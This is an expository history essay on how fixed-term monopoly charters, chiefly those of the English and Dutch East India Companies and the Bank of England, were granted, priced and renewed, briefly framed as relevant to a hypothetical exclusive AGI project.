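# Charter renewals of chartered trading and banking monopolies

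## What a fixed-term charter was and how renewal worked

A chartered monopoly was a company or bank that a government had legally created and given the right to keep competitors out of its business. From the seventeenth century to the nineteenth, governments in England (later Britain), the Dutch Republic and the United States granted these charters for a limited number of years. As each term ran down, the government had to renew the grant, narrow it or let it end. The main cases are the English East India Company, founded in 1600 to trade with Asia, and its Dutch counterpart of 1602; the Bank of England, founded in 1694 to lend money to a government at war; and the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress created in 1791 and 1816. Parliament renewed the Bank of England's charter nine times between 1694 and 1844. Anyone who proposes to give one project the exclusive right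 to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) has to say how a government would handle the same choice.

### What a charter granted

A charter was a grant by a monarch or legislature that created a corporation and stated its powers and privileges. The *Charter of the East India Company*, granted by Elizabeth I on 31 December 1600, made the Earl of Cumberland and 215 knights, aldermen and merchants (as listed in the state papers on British History Online) "one body corporate and politick". A corporation could own land, sue and be sued, and seal contracts under its own name, and it continued to exist when its members died or sold out. Parliament listed nearly the same capacities in the *Bank of England Act 1694*.

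The second element was the exclusive privilege, the part of a charter that forbade everyone else to enter the holder's trade. *The Constitution of the First English East India Company*, on ibiblio, goes through Elizabeth's charter clause by clause. The charter reserved to the Company for fifteen years all English trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan, except in places that a friendly Christian ruler already held. Any other subject of the queen who traded there without the Company's licence risked prison and the loss of ship and cargo. Contemporaries called such traders interlopers, a word that covered both smugglers and well-connected merchants who carried a licence from the king.

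Some charters also delegated powers of government. In 1602 the States-General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, gave the Dutch company a 21-year monopoly and the power to make war and peace, seize foreign ships, found colonies, build forts and coin money. In return, the States-General required an oath of fidelity, customs dues and the right to inspect the company's accounts.

Bogart (2017), in *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England*, gives three reasons why a ruler would shut most of the country's merchants out of a promising trade: tax revenue, a source of loans in an emergency, and help with governing at home and abroad. He cites a count of 28 chartered companies in English foreign trade between 1555 and 1640, most of them with a regional monopoly. The East India Company paid special customs duties, handed over a share of the ships it captured and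 defended English trade in Asia against other Europeans, all of which a poor monarchy would have struggled to arrange itself. Monopoly can also be defended on efficiency grounds. Trade in Asia was violent and letters took months, so a single armed company may have coped better than many small ones. Bogart does not dismiss this argument, but he thinks the monopoly existed mainly because it suited the monarch. Later kings readily licensed interlopers when they needed money or allies, which fits his reading better than the efficiency argument.

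Loans became the main motive for granting charters in the 1690s. The government borrowed from a group of investors, made them a corporation and gave the corporation privileges. This method was used first for the Bank of England, then for the East India trade and then for the South Sea Company. *Paying for Privilege* (Broz and Grossman, 2003), a study of the Bank's charters, describes three advantages for the Treasury. It owed interest but did not have to repay the principal, so the same tax revenue could support a larger debt. It dealt with one creditor instead of thousands. Investors who wanted their money back could sell their shares, at no cost to the government.

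A company's existence as a corporation and its exclusive privileges could begin and end at different times. The Bank of England became a corporation in 1694 but had no monopoly until Parliament granted one in 1697, which it strengthened in 1708. The East India Company lost its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 but carried on as a company. The *Bank of England Act 1833* reflects this distinction. In vLex's copy, it gives an existing corporation "certain Privileges, for a limited Period". Saying that a charter "ended" can therefore mean either that the company lost its privileges or that it ceased to be a corporation, and in several of the cases the difference is worth a great deal of money.

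### Three ways for a term to end

The simplest arrangement was revocation on notice. Under the East India Company's charter of 1600, the crown could cancel the grant with two years' warning if the Asian trade proved unprofitable to the realm, and was to renew it for another fifteen years if the trade proved beneficial. Bogart calls the monopoly's legal foundation weak because the crown could end it by giving notice, without repaying anything or having to prove much. In 1609 James I replaced the fixed term with a grant "forever", but he and his heirs could still withdraw it if they judged the trade unprofitable. Only the crown could use this power, so when the House of Commons wanted the Company gone in February 1693, it had to ask William III to dissolve it on three years' warning, as his charter allowed him to do. William replied that he would consider it, according to a 1690s tract reproduced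 in the text collection Linguistic DNA, and in October he gave the Company a new charter.

Another reason for that new charter was that the Company had missed a quarterly payment of a tax on its stock, which put all its earlier charters in doubt. Breach of a condition could void a grant even if no one had planned to end it.

The Bank of England's founders obtained a much stronger position. The 1694 statute, in the full text at British History Online, set an option date of 1 August 1705. An option date is the first date on which the government may end the grant, usually after giving notice and repaying what it owes the holder. At any time afterwards, Parliament could give twelve months' notice and repay the £1.2 million it had borrowed, with any arrears of interest, and the corporation would then "absolutely cease and determine". If 1 August 1705 passed without notice or repayment, the charter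 would not expire, and the Bank would stay in business on its existing terms for as long as the government left the debt unpaid.

Renewal in such a system meant a new act that postponed the option date. The first, the *Bank of England Act 1696*, moved it to 1 August 1710. It also raised the cost of ending the Bank, since Parliament would now have to repay other government debts held by the Bank as well as the original loan. Under the act, the corporation would cease "in such Case and not till then".

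Congress gave the First and Second Banks of the United States charters that expired automatically. The 1791 act created the First Bank as a corporation that "shall so continue, until the fourth day of March" 1811, according to the text on Mount Vernon's *First Bank of the United States* page. Nobody had to give notice or repay a loan for the charter to end. Congress chartered the Second Bank in April 1816 with a capital of $35 million and a similar twenty-year term. The University of Groningen's *Second Bank of the United States (1816-1836)* recounts that President Andrew Jackson vetoed a renewal bill in 1832, no other bill reached him, and the charter ran out in 1836. A privilege lapses in this way when nobody acts to extend it or when attempts to extend it fail.

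Opponents of the Bank of England needed a decision of Parliament and a very large sum of money to end it after its option date. The Second Bank would expire unless its supporters won the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. A divided government would therefore tend to keep a monopoly under the English arrangement and lose it under the American one, even if opinion were divided the same way in both cases.

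### Royal grants and acts of a legislature

The security of a monopoly also depended on who had granted it. The monarch issued the early East India charters under the great seal, without a vote in Parliament. They gave the Company a monopoly against other subjects, but the king or his successor could undercut it by granting similar rights to someone else. In 1604 James I licensed Sir Edward Michelborne to trade inside the Company's territory and declared that this grant overrode all earlier ones.

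After the revolution of 1688 had strengthened Parliament, the Commons attacked the royal grant by resolving that all subjects had an equal right to trade to the East Indies unless an act of Parliament prohibited them. William III had already told the Commons that he needed its agreement to settle the trade. From then on, a monopoly that rested only on the king's seal was much less valuable, and the holders went to Parliament for protection. The Bank of England had parliamentary protection from the start because its royal charter rested on a statute.

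A statute protected the holder against the king and the courts' doubts about him, but it gave no legal protection against a later statute. English law placed no constitutional limit on what an act of Parliament could do, so Parliament could have rewritten or abolished the Bank's charter in any year, whatever option date an earlier Parliament had set. Broz and Grossman make this point against historians who attribute the Bank's security to independent judges. A judge could stop ministers from breaking the charter, but a new act cancelling it would not have broken any law.

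The option date did not bind Parliament, but Parliament had reasons to respect it, mostly financial ones. If Parliament broke its word, it would still have owed the loan and would have lost a lender it expected to need in the next war. Investors in any replacement bank would also have asked for higher interest to cover the risk of the same treatment. Both sides could treat a change of terms as ordinary bargaining once the date had arrived, but an earlier change would look like default. This constraint was stronger when the government expected to borrow again soon.

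Charter holders still disliked fixed terms. The East India Company made the best case against them in the early 1690s, when its critics proposed to wind up its stock after 21 years and invite new subscribers. The Company replied that this was like making a man plant a great orchard and then leave it. It had spent between £250,000 and £300,000 on a fortified settlement at Bencoolen in Sumatra, expected to spend another £200,000, and had so far received nothing towards the cost. The objection is serious for any business with heavy early spending, because a short term discourages the investment that the government wants. But when the government grants a monopoly, nobody knows what it will turn out to be worth, so a permanent grant would fix the price in ignorance.

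### The price of a renewal

What the two sides bargained over was monopoly rent, meaning profit above what the holder could earn if others were free to compete. An invented case shows how both could gain. Suppose a company earns £150,000 a year with its privilege and would earn £50,000 in an open trade. The rent is £100,000 a year. Its privilege is about to expire, and the government offers ten more years in exchange for a single payment now. With interest at 5 percent, money that arrives later is worth less today, and the value of a yearly sum R over n years at interest rate i is

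R × [1 − (1 + i)^−n] / i

which here comes to about £772,000. The company would pay anything up to that figure and still be better off than without the privilege.

The government's lowest acceptable price depends on its alternatives. Suppose a group of interlopers offers £300,000 for the same ten years, and opening the trade to everyone would bring in less. Any price between £300,000 and £772,000 then leaves both the company and the government better off than their next best choice. At £500,000, the government gets £200,000 more than the interlopers would have paid, and the company keeps £272,000 of rent. The final price within that range depends on patience, information and political friends. Customers and excluded merchants have no part in the bargaining, although the rent comes out of what customers pay and what excluded merchants fail to earn.

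Companies often paid by lending to the government at below-market interest, which makes the price hard to see. If the company lends £2 million for the ten years at 3 percent when the market rate is 5 percent, the government saves £40,000 a year, which has a present value of about £309,000. The price is therefore near the bottom of the range, even though the loan is £2 million.

The value of a renewal also depends on when it is agreed. If the old privilege still has five years to run, the ten extra years are worth only about £605,000 now, because they begin later. A renewal agreed well before the option date or expiry should therefore be cheaper, and a government that seeks one is usually short of cash.

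An option date changes the range more than anything else. The holder keeps its privilege if nothing happens, so it is paying only to remove a risk. If it sees a one-in-four chance that the government will find the money and close it down, and expects that it would then lose the privilege for the whole ten years, the most it will pay drops from £772,000 to £193,000. The least the government will accept also falls, because the government cannot take the interlopers' £300,000 until it has repaid the old debt.

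Members of Parliament argued in these terms. In 1781, when the prime minister, Lord North, proposed to extend the Bank of England's privileges in return for a loan of £2 million at 3 percent, Sir George Savile told the Commons that "the public had an estate to sell" and asked what the estate was worth. North put the public's gain at £300,000 to £500,000. Savile thought the government was selling something worth several million pounds for £150,000. They disagreed partly about the arithmetic and partly about what counted as rent. Savile attributed all the Bank's profits to its charter, while North and the Bank's governor credited some of them to its reputation, its large capital and the work of its directors. No one could settle this from the accounts, because no one had ever observed what the Bank would earn under open competition.

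Each renewal therefore raises the same questions. The hardest to answer is often who moved first. For the Bank of England, Broz and Grossman found that records of the talks before each renewal either never existed or have not survived. The timing of the talks shows which side was under pressure; Savile's other complaint in 1781 was that the government was selling five years early, in the middle of a war. The price has to include cheap loans and lower interest on old debts as well as cash. The opponents may be rivals who want the monopoly for themselves or merchants who want it abolished, and only the rivals can offer the government a payment to match the holder's. The last question is what would have happened if nobody had acted. Opponents who could stop a renewal in Washington might have achieved nothing in London, where they would have had to carry a decision through Parliament and find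 the money to repay the Bank.

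## The English East India Company, 1600 to 1744: a monopoly reopened whenever the government needed money

Between 1600 and 1744 the English East India Company obtained about a dozen charters and acts that granted or confirmed its monopoly. The government was usually short of money when it issued them, and a rival group had often made an offer, but none was issued because an earlier term had expired.

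The crown could cancel the charter of 1600 on two years' notice. In November 1601 Elizabeth protested at the Company's "slackness" and pointed to the more energetic Dutch, according to the history of India on ibiblio, and by 1603 her Privy Council had lost patience and pushed the Company into planning a second voyage. Neither she nor her successors, James I and Charles I, gave notice, but both kings licensed other people to trade within the Company's monopoly.

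### Licences, forced loans and gifts, 1604 to 1688

James had already licensed Sir Edward Michelborne in 1604, and in 1607 he gave Richard Penkevell a grant to find a northern passage to China. The Company responded by obtaining the charter of 1609, with its grant "forever". In 1617 James chartered a Scottish East India Company under Sir James Cunningham, a Scottish privy councillor. Bogart points out that James was also king of Scotland and used the Scottish seal, so he did not technically breach the English charter. The East India Company and the Levant Company, which held the monopoly of trade with the eastern Mediterranean, then paid Cunningham's group to give up its licence, even though the king had already granted them the rights they were buying back.

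The kings also tried to become partners. James offered to invest in 1624, and a 1628 scheme would have given Charles a fifth of the stock and profits in return for royal protection. The Company refused both times, in 1624 because a business shared with the king would end up belonging to him. In 1635 Charles licensed a syndicate promoted by the merchant William Courteen and the courtier Endymion Porter, and he later took a £10,000 stake in it. When the Company protested, he replied that it had neglected to make discoveries and settlements in Asia and so had no legal grounds to complain. Courteen's voyages mostly failed, but they did the Company a good deal of financial damage.

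The king licensed a rival rather than withdraw the Company's charter because revocation would have lost him the customs revenue he received from the Company and a possible lender. The licence also let him sell part of the Company's privilege a second time.

In 1641, as his quarrel with Parliament worsened, Charles made the Company lend him its stock of pepper, worth £63,283. About half was never repaid. Bogart treats this as the precedent for later loans in exchange for promises to respect the monopoly. In 1649, under the republic that followed the civil war, a group of interlopers and the Company offered the Council of State competing loans of £4,000 and £6,000 respectively. The Council recommended that the two merge, which they did in 1650. The Company lent another £50,000 in 1655 and received a new charter in 1657. In 1660 the restored monarchy annulled that charter and cancelled the republic's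 debts to the Company, so the loans gave the Company little security once the republic fell.

The Company gave Charles II silver plate worth about £3,000 and his brother £1,000 in cash, obtained a charter in 1662 and lent the king £10,000. Much larger loans followed in the 1660s and 1670s. A charter of 1676 ended a campaign by interlopers, the Levant Company and the woollen industry against the monopoly. The *House of Commons Journal Volume 12* records that a parliamentary committee later inspected the Company's books and found dividends totalling 390½ percent between October 1661 and April 1681. Those profits attracted a new group with £1 million for a rival joint-stock company, which would trade with a common fund of its investors' money. Charles turned the group down. The Company's governor, Sir Josiah Child, was a firm supporter of the king, and the Company had given Charles 10,000 guineas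 and promised a similar present every New Year's Day.

### The rival bid of 1698

Child's politics became a liability after the revolution of 1688. The Company had tied itself to the Tories, the party friendlier to royal authority, while its opponents, including the former director Thomas Papillon, worked with the Whigs. Papillon's syndicate raised £180,000 in 1690 to influence Parliament. In 1695 the Commons investigated allegations that the Company had spent more than £200,000 on the king and members of Parliament. The charters that William III granted the Company in 1693 did little to secure its monopoly, because the Commons no longer accepted that a king could grant one without an act of Parliament.

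William also had a war with France to pay for. Bogart puts the Company's offer at £500,000 at 4 percent interest. According to the Journal of the House of Commons, the governor presented a formal proposal to the Commons on 4 May 1698, offering £700,000 in return for 31 years of exclusive trade under an act of Parliament. The smaller figure may have been an earlier offer. The rival syndicate offered £2 million at 8 percent, provided that it received the exclusive trade itself.

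The loan was expensive. Interest was £160,000 a year, compared with £20,000 on a loan of £500,000 at 4 percent, so the extra £1.5 million cost the government more than 9 percent a year. In the usual rents-for-loans bargain, the government protected a monopoly in return for cheap credit. Here it wanted the loan for its size, when its entire funded debt was £3.4 million. Parliament met the interest with duties on salt and on stamped paper and parchment.

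On 26 May the Commons adopted the £2 million plan. Some members tried to strike out the words that made the trade exclusive, but lost by 126 votes to 99, according to the Journal of the House of Commons. The size of the minority is not enough to show that support for free trade was substantial.

A Mr Brereton was one of the tellers (the members who count each side's votes) for those 99, and on 10 June he also counted the 99 votes against the syndicate's bill. Some of the May minority were probably friends of the old Company trying to spoil the rival's offer, since few investors would lend £2 million for a trade open to everyone.

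Also on 10 June, the old Company matched the bid, offering to raise up to £2 million on the same 8 percent fund if Parliament gave it the exclusive trade. The House still gave the syndicate's bill a second reading, by 135 votes to 99, according to the Journal of the House of Commons. Money alone cannot explain the choice if the two offers were equal.

The two offers were equal on paper, but the Company was less able to raise the money. Its own proposal valued its stock at half the nominal amount. It had lost ships to the French and had asked its shareholders for more money in 1695 and again in 1697, according to its statement in the Journal of the House of Commons for 15 June. Five days later, its supporters pledged £200,000 as a first payment, while the syndicate reported £1.35 million already underwritten, according to two papers in the same Journal. Even members with no party loyalty therefore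 had reason to prefer the syndicate.

### Was the act passed in 1697 or 1698?

Parliament passed the act in 1698, but Bogart dates it to 1697, and legislation.gov.uk lists it as the *East India Company Act 1697*. The Journal of the House of Commons confirms that the Lords agreed to the bill on 5 July 1698 and that William gave his assent the same day. The act carries the earlier year because, by legal convention, acts of the English Parliament took effect from the first day of the session, according to the notes to *English, Scottish, Irish and Great Britain legislation*. This session had opened on 3 December 1697.

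Bogart stresses that the deficit reached 1.4 times tax revenue in 1697, and suggests that with a smaller deficit the Company's modest offer might have been enough. But Parliament made the decision in 1698, a year for which his own table shows a surplus of about £450,000. His argument survives in a weaker form, because the government still had military bills to pay after the fighting stopped. In *An Act for raising a Sum not exceeding Two Millions*, printed in Statutes of the Realm, Parliament set aside much of the session's money for army and navy services, including those already "performed".

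### Whigs, Tories and the merger

Bogart's evidence for the party link comes from the History of Parliament, a set of biographies of every member. He searched them for members who spoke, made a motion or acted as teller on the Company's affairs, and counted each member once per session for each side he took. In the Parliament of 1690 to 1695, when the Tories had a slight majority, they made up 59 percent of those who acted for the Company and 24 percent of those who acted against it. Between 1695 and 1700, when the Whigs had the majority, they made up 23 percent of its supporters and 62 percent of its opponents. All ten members who acted for it in 1701 were Tories.

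The pattern is clear, and Bogart's statistical tests make it very unlikely to be chance. The tests look stronger than they are, however, because they count a member several times if he was active in several sessions. The counts are also a poor guide to votes. In the session of 1697 to 1698, Bogart finds twelve members acting for the Company and ten against, yet the Company lost the important divisions. The data do establish that each party backed a different company. The Whig chancellor of the exchequer, Charles Montagu, argued strongly for the syndicate and had close ties to Samuel Shepheard, one of its largest investors.

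The new subscribers received the sole right to trade from 29 September 1698, but Parliament let the old Company continue until 29 September 1701, so England temporarily had two East India companies with a legal right to the trade. After 29 September 1711, Parliament could end the new privilege by giving three years' notice and repaying the £2 million.

The two companies agreed to merge in 1701, signed the deal soon after Queen Anne came to the throne in 1702, and completed it in 1709. Bogart says that the old Company forced the merger once the Tories had regained power, and the timing fits. But an early round of talks began on the motion of a "Mr. Papillon", according to *An Account of what has passed in the Treaty*, a contemporary tract on Distant Reader. If this was the Whig merchant, at least one of the old Company's leading enemies wanted an agreement too. Shareholders on both sides had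 a motive to merge, since competition would reduce the profits that made an exclusive trade worth £2 million.

Just before the merger was complete, Anne's government, in the middle of another war with France, demanded an interest-free loan of £1.2 million from the united Company. In return it confirmed the monopoly for at least eighteen years. After that the government could end the monopoly by giving three years' notice and repaying everything it owed the Company, now £3.2 million, or about three-fifths of a year's public revenue. The new loan was close to a gift, because it earned no interest and the Company could expect its money back only if it lost its monopoly.

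### Paying for more time, 1712 to 1744

Parliament extended the privilege three more times by 1744, each time before the earliest date on which the trade could be opened. The last extension came 25 years before that date.

| Year of agreement | What the Company gave | Monopoly guaranteed until at least | Years left on the old guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1709 | £1.2 million lent without interest | 1727 | 2 |
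| 1712 | No payment mentioned by Bogart | 1733 | 15 |
| 1730 | £200,000 and lower interest on £3.2 million | 1769 | 3 |
| 1744 | £1 million lent at 3 percent | 1780 | 25 |

The Company came closest to losing the trade again at the 1730 renewal. Merchants from London, Bristol and Liverpool petitioned for a new company that would control the trade and license individual traders for a fee. They also offered to take over the government's debt to the Company at a lower rate of interest, in five payments totalling £3.2 million. This would have removed the main obstacle to ending the monopoly, which was the government's need to find the money for repayment itself. The Commons rejected the petition by 223 votes to 138.

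The petitioners still affected the price of renewal. In the same session the Company gained another 36 years of monopoly by paying £200,000 and accepting a lower interest rate on the government's old debt to it. Each percentage point saved the Treasury £32,000 a year. On these figures the Company did well, since the £200,000 was only about half of one year's customs revenue from its trade.

Bogart attributes the challenge to the Company's weak position in the governing party. After 1715 the Company had shifted its allegiance to the Whigs, who now dominated Parliament, and it cultivated their leader, Sir Robert Walpole. Yet in the Parliament of 1727 to 1734 only 28 percent of its directors in the Commons were Whigs, compared with nearly half of all members. Bogart's percentages for directors are based on five to eight men, so one or two could change them substantially. The petitioners had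 the support of Tories and of Whigs who thought Walpole corrupt, but the Company still won by 85 votes when its connections were supposedly at their worst. This suggests that Walpole's backing mattered more than the number of directors in the House.

In 1744 there was no comparable rival. Britain was at war again, the deficit had grown by £9 million since 1740, and the Company lent the government £1 million at 3 percent. In return, its monopoly was extended by eleven years, starting in 1769. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that extension was worth less than a third as much as one starting immediately. Bogart says that the government forced the loan on the Company, and the poor terms for the Company support his view.

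### Did the monopoly become secure after 1744?

Bogart argues that 1744 was the last time the government reopened the privilege early, and that afterwards the government and the Company renegotiated it only when the guaranteed term ran out. The renewal dates support his main point. The next renewal came in 1781, after the guarantee to 1780 had ended, and the one after that in 1793, after a guarantee to 1791. No government in those years licensed a competitor as James I had.

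The claim is safest if limited to the exclusive right to trade with Asia. By Bogart's own account, the government began taking £400,000 a year from the Company in 1767, with conditions on its dividends, when the guarantee still had thirteen years to run. In 1773 the government lent the Company £1.4 million and extended its privileges in the North American tea trade, which seems to conflict with his statement that no legislation changed its trading privileges before 1781. The guarantee of the monopoly did not protect shareholders' profits, although the annual payments came out of new revenues from Bengal, which nobody had bargained over in 1744.

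Political stability is the less convincing of Bogart's two causes on timing. The Whigs had controlled the Commons since 1715, and a change of party was no longer likely to bring a rival company into favour. This helps to explain why the Company survived in 1730, but not why the government came back for money in 1730 and 1744, well into the period of Whig rule.

The Company lent to the government in each war up to 1750 but made no such loan during the Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763. The length of its guarantee cannot explain the difference, because it had 25 years left in 1744 and 24 in 1756. A stronger system of taxing and borrowing fits better, since it reduced the government's need for an emergency lender. Tax revenue per head rose by more than 60 percent between 1690 and 1750, and the government learned to raise large sums from the public by selling the Three Percent Consol, a bond that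 paid 3 percent a year indefinitely and that the government could redeem when it chose. However, this evidence comes from only one war, and by 1757 the Company was fighting a war of its own in Bengal, which gave the government another reason not to press it for cash.

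## The Dutch East India Company, 1602 to 1799: renewed until the state took it over

In England, the monopoly came up for sale because the government needed money and a rival group was ready to supply it. The Dutch Republic also fought expensive wars through much of the seventeenth century, and its East India Company (the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie, or VOC) also had a charter with an end date, but no rival ever displaced it. The VOC's charter ran, with renewals, until the end of 1799, and the company's own shareholders led the angriest campaign over a renewal.

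### A charter that merged the rivals first

Between 1595 and 1602 merchants in several Dutch ports sent 80 ships to Asia, raising capital for one expedition at a time. Competition reduced their profits, and they had begun to merge town by town. The States General forced a national merger because it wanted one strong company to use against Spain and Portugal. According to the Nationaal Archief's *Introduction to the Archives of the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*, Zeeland resisted because it feared being absorbed by Amsterdam, and agreed only after Prince Maurits, the Republic's military leader, intervened.

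The old companies became six chambers of the new one. Amsterdam received half of all operations, Zeeland a quarter, and Delft, Rotterdam, Hoorn and Enkhuizen a sixteenth each. All 76 directors of the earlier companies kept their positions, and a central board of seventeen, the Heren XVII, set policy. The merchants best placed to attack the monopoly were therefore part of it from the start, which was not true of the English companies until 1709.

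The States General issued the charter on 20 March 1602. It opened by crediting the country's prosperity mainly to trade (Reynders and Gerritsen 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*). But the States General also kept the leading position in the company for itself (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker 2010, *An Admiralty for Asia*).

The monopoly was to last 21 years, but shareholders committed their capital for only ten. In 1612 the directors were to present a general account, wind up the first capital fund and repay it along with the profits. Shareholders could then decide whether to invest in a new fund for the rest of the monopoly.

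### How the accounting of 1612 was set aside

The trouble began with the company's finances, which *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker 2012) reconstructs from the chambers' accounts. Shareholders paid in 6.4 million guilders in four instalments, the last only 8.3 percent of the total, because the founders expected the first returning cargoes to pay for later fleets. Instead, the company kept ships and soldiers in Asia to fight the Spanish and Portuguese, and the average tour of duty grew to more than three years. In 1608 and 1609 it could send out only three small ships.

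Cornelis Matelieff, who had commanded the second fleet, returned in 1608 and pressed the directors and leading politicians for a permanent base in Asia under a governor-general. He saw that the liquidation due in 1612 was an obstacle. Existing shareholders had no reason to pay for forts that would earn nothing before then, and new investors would not subscribe in 1612 to a company without a secure position. The English company made much the same complaint in the 1690s with its story of the orchard. Matelieff proposed that the States General ignore the liquidation and make the company permanent.

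In May 1609 Isaac Le Maire, a former director who had left after a quarrel over policy, petitioned against the idea. He told Johan van Oldenbarnevelt, the Republic's leading statesman, that it would be illegal and unfair to shareholders, and that nobody would invest in a successor without dividends, full accounts and a liquidation. Le Maire later speculated against VOC shares and became known as an embittered renegade, but Gelderblom and colleagues consider his petition a fair legal argument.

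The directors responded by declaring dividends of 162.5 percent of the capital, or 10.4 million guilders, between 1610 and 1612. This equalled the investors' original stake plus 6.25 percent interest for each of ten years, so the board could claim to have met a central obligation of the charter. But it did not have the cash, so it offered most of the dividend in mace and nutmeg, valued at the company's own official prices. Many shareholders refused to take it.

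In July 1612 the States General formally released the company from the liquidation. Shareholders who had turned down the spices received 57.5 percent in cash that year and were promised 42.5 percent in 1613 and 62.5 percent, in cash or nutmeg, in 1616. The Enkhuizen chamber extended its payments to 1618.

The States General probably let the company keep its shareholders' capital because it would otherwise have had to pay for the war in Asia. The directors had asked for a subsidy, arguing that a commercial company should not bear costs incurred for the country. Between 1609 and 1612 they received 390,000 guilders in tax relief, plus some ships and guns, but the VOC's war costs in 1609 alone exceeded 400,000 guilders. Letting the company keep the capital cost the treasury nothing. These sums only suggest this motive, but the States General also backed the directors when they ignored the charter's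 rules on dividends.

A patient investor eventually got back his stake with simple interest and still owned his share, but he lost the right to see the accounts and then withdraw his capital. From 1612 he could leave only by selling his share to someone who knew equally little about the accounts. Because the company had broken its promise to the first investors, it could hardly ask the public to subscribe for new shares, so it borrowed to expand. Its debts reached about 5 million guilders by May 1620 and over 8 million, more than its original capital, by March 1623.

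### The shareholders' protest of 1622

The renewal gave shareholders another chance to demand the accounts. The directors had tried to calm them with a dividend of 37.5 percent in 1620, but in 1621 and 1622 dissenting shareholders ran a pamphlet campaign larger than any the Republic had seen. They accused the directors of abusing their power and enriching themselves, and asked the States General not to renew the charter until the accounts were public. They also wanted shareholders to approve borrowing and large investors to vote on new directors, and cited the English company as an example.

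The directors had private reasons to keep the books closed. They had pledged their persons and goods for the company's debts in the customary form of bond, and those debts were now large enough to bankrupt them all. The Nationaal Archief interprets the 1602 charter as freeing them from such claims. Gelderblom and colleagues once agreed, but changed their minds after finding surviving bonds and a 1611 case in which Zeeland threatened directors with prison over unpaid import duties.

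In December 1622 the States General renewed the charter for 21 years from January 1623. The new charter cut the directors' commission by basing part of it on net instead of gross proceeds, and limited their terms to three years. It also let "principal shareholders" inspect the general accounts, help draw up a list of three candidates for each vacant directorship, and send nine of their number to advise the Heren XVII. Principal shareholders had to own as much stock as a director, which was 6,000 guilders in Amsterdam or Zeeland and 3,000 in the smaller chambers.

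The principal shareholders gained no veto over borrowing, and in Holland the burgomasters still chose the new director from the list. The renewal also came before the accounts were ready. The directors promised that a committee of shareholders would draft them for publication, but then obstructed its work, with the support of the provincial assembly of Holland, until the committee gave up after several years. The three-year limit was soon ignored, and most directors stayed in office until they died. In October 1623 the Amsterdam directors denied that creditors had any claim on the people who signed the company's bonds.

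Gelderblom and colleagues judge that the protesters had the law and the better arguments on their side. But the protesters were shareholders, and if the States General had refused to renew the charter, the company would have lost the monopoly that supported the value of their shares. They therefore could not credibly threaten to prefer that outcome. The English syndicate of 1698 did not have this problem because it wanted the privilege for itself.

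### Friesland, the West India Company and the renewal of 1647

The second term ended on 31 December 1643, and this time outsiders made demands. *Van octrooi tot fooi* (Deelstra, 2017), a Leiden University thesis, follows sixteen notables from Friesland, a northern province without a chamber. In April 1642 they drafted their own charter. They wanted a chamber in the VOC with a ninth of its trade, or some other quota, and failing that a separate Frisian company with a term of fifty years. The Heren XVII turned their delegates away in September, and the Frisians took the case to the States General.

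Each of the seven provinces had one vote there. Sybrant Jaspers, a Leeuwarden merchant, toured the provinces hoping to unite the five that felt slighted by Holland and Zeeland, which would have been enough for a majority. He failed, and Deelstra attributes this to pressure from Holland. The Nationaal Archief dates directors' seats for Gelderland, Utrecht and Friesland to 1613 and 1614, and seats for Overijssel and Groningen to 1642. If those dates are right, all five provinces had something to lose by attacking the company, which may be a simpler explanation. Deelstra treats Friesland's seat as its consolation prize from this campaign, which conflicts with the archive's earlier date.

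He also argues that the Frisians never wanted their own company and used the threat of one as leverage. His reason is that a sovereign province could have chartered a company without asking anybody. This is plausible but not conclusive, because the States General had reserved the Asian trade to the VOC in 1602, and a Frisian ship sailing with only a provincial charter would have been an interloper.

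The Dutch West India Company, which operated in the Atlantic, proposed instead to merge with the VOC, whose capital it needed for its war against the Portuguese in Brazil. The States General did not issue the new charter until 22 June 1647, three and a half years after the old one had expired. The Nationaal Archief dates this renewal to 1642, when the bargaining was under way. According to a popular history, About the North's *Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*, the VOC paid the States General 1.5 million guilders for a term lasting until 1672. The payment was nearly a quarter of the VOC's original capital and was probably the price of avoiding the merger.

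| Renewal | New end of term | Length | What the VOC gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1622 | 31 December 1643 | 21 years | Limited rights for large shareholders |
| 22 June 1647 | 1672 | About 25 years | 1.5 million guilders; directors' seats for several towns |
| 17 February 1665 | End of 1700 | About 28 years beyond the old term | A director's seat for Gouda |
| Later renewals | 31 December 1799 | 99 years in all | Money or naval support, when the state asked for it in wartime |

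The date and term of the 1665 renewal come from a printed charter listed in the Short-Title Catalogue Netherlands, a bibliography of early Dutch books. The States General granted the renewal about seven years before the old term ended, just as a war with England began. The timing resembles that of the early wartime renewals in London.

### Was a renewal ever in doubt?

The charter's terms were in doubt in 1622 and again in the 1640s, but the monopoly was never in much danger. The shareholders wanted it better run, the towns wanted a share in running it, and the West India Company wanted the VOC's money. Only Friesland's fallback plan would have ended the VOC's exclusive right, and Friesland could not get a majority for it. The best evidence is the gap after 1643, when the charter's term had run out and several groups were unhappy. This was an ideal opportunity for anyone who wanted open trade,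 yet the VOC carried on and nobody else obtained a charter.

Outside towns were easy to satisfy one at a time with seats in the company's chambers. Haarlem and Leiden each gained a seat in the Amsterdam chamber, which they could take up from 1648. Dordrecht and Alkmaar gained places elsewhere, and Gouda followed in 1665. A town with a seat could influence appointments and contracts, which gave it a reason to defend the company at the next renewal. Leiden was a cloth town, and manufacturers in similar British towns later lobbied against the English company. The British Parliament had no comparable way to offer Bristol or Liverpool a permanent place on a company's board.

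The flow of money between company and state explains more than share ownership does, since excluded merchants could buy shares in both the VOC and the English East India Company. In its early decades the VOC received help from the state instead of lending to it: 300,000 guilders from Zeeland in 1606, tax relief from 1609 to 1612, and the loan of warships worth about half a million guilders in 1619. A rival could not simply offer a larger loan, as the London syndicate did, because it would have had to replace a fleet and a chain of forts in the middle of a war. When the Republic did ask for money at later renewals, it asked the VOC, and no organised rival existed to make a competing offer.

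### War, debt and the state takeover

The VOC's position weakened long before its charter ended. According to figures from the Nationaal Archief, between 1640 and 1700 it spent 370 million guilders on ships, outfitting, and the money and goods it sent to Asia, and sold the return cargoes for 577 million. Between 1700 and 1795 it spent 1,608 million and sold the cargoes for 1,633 million. The surplus fell from 207 million guilders over the first 60 years to 25 million over the next 95, and the company still had to pay interest and dividends out of it. Its trading and governing operations in Asia lost money every year in the eighteenth century, so it depended on its auctions at home.

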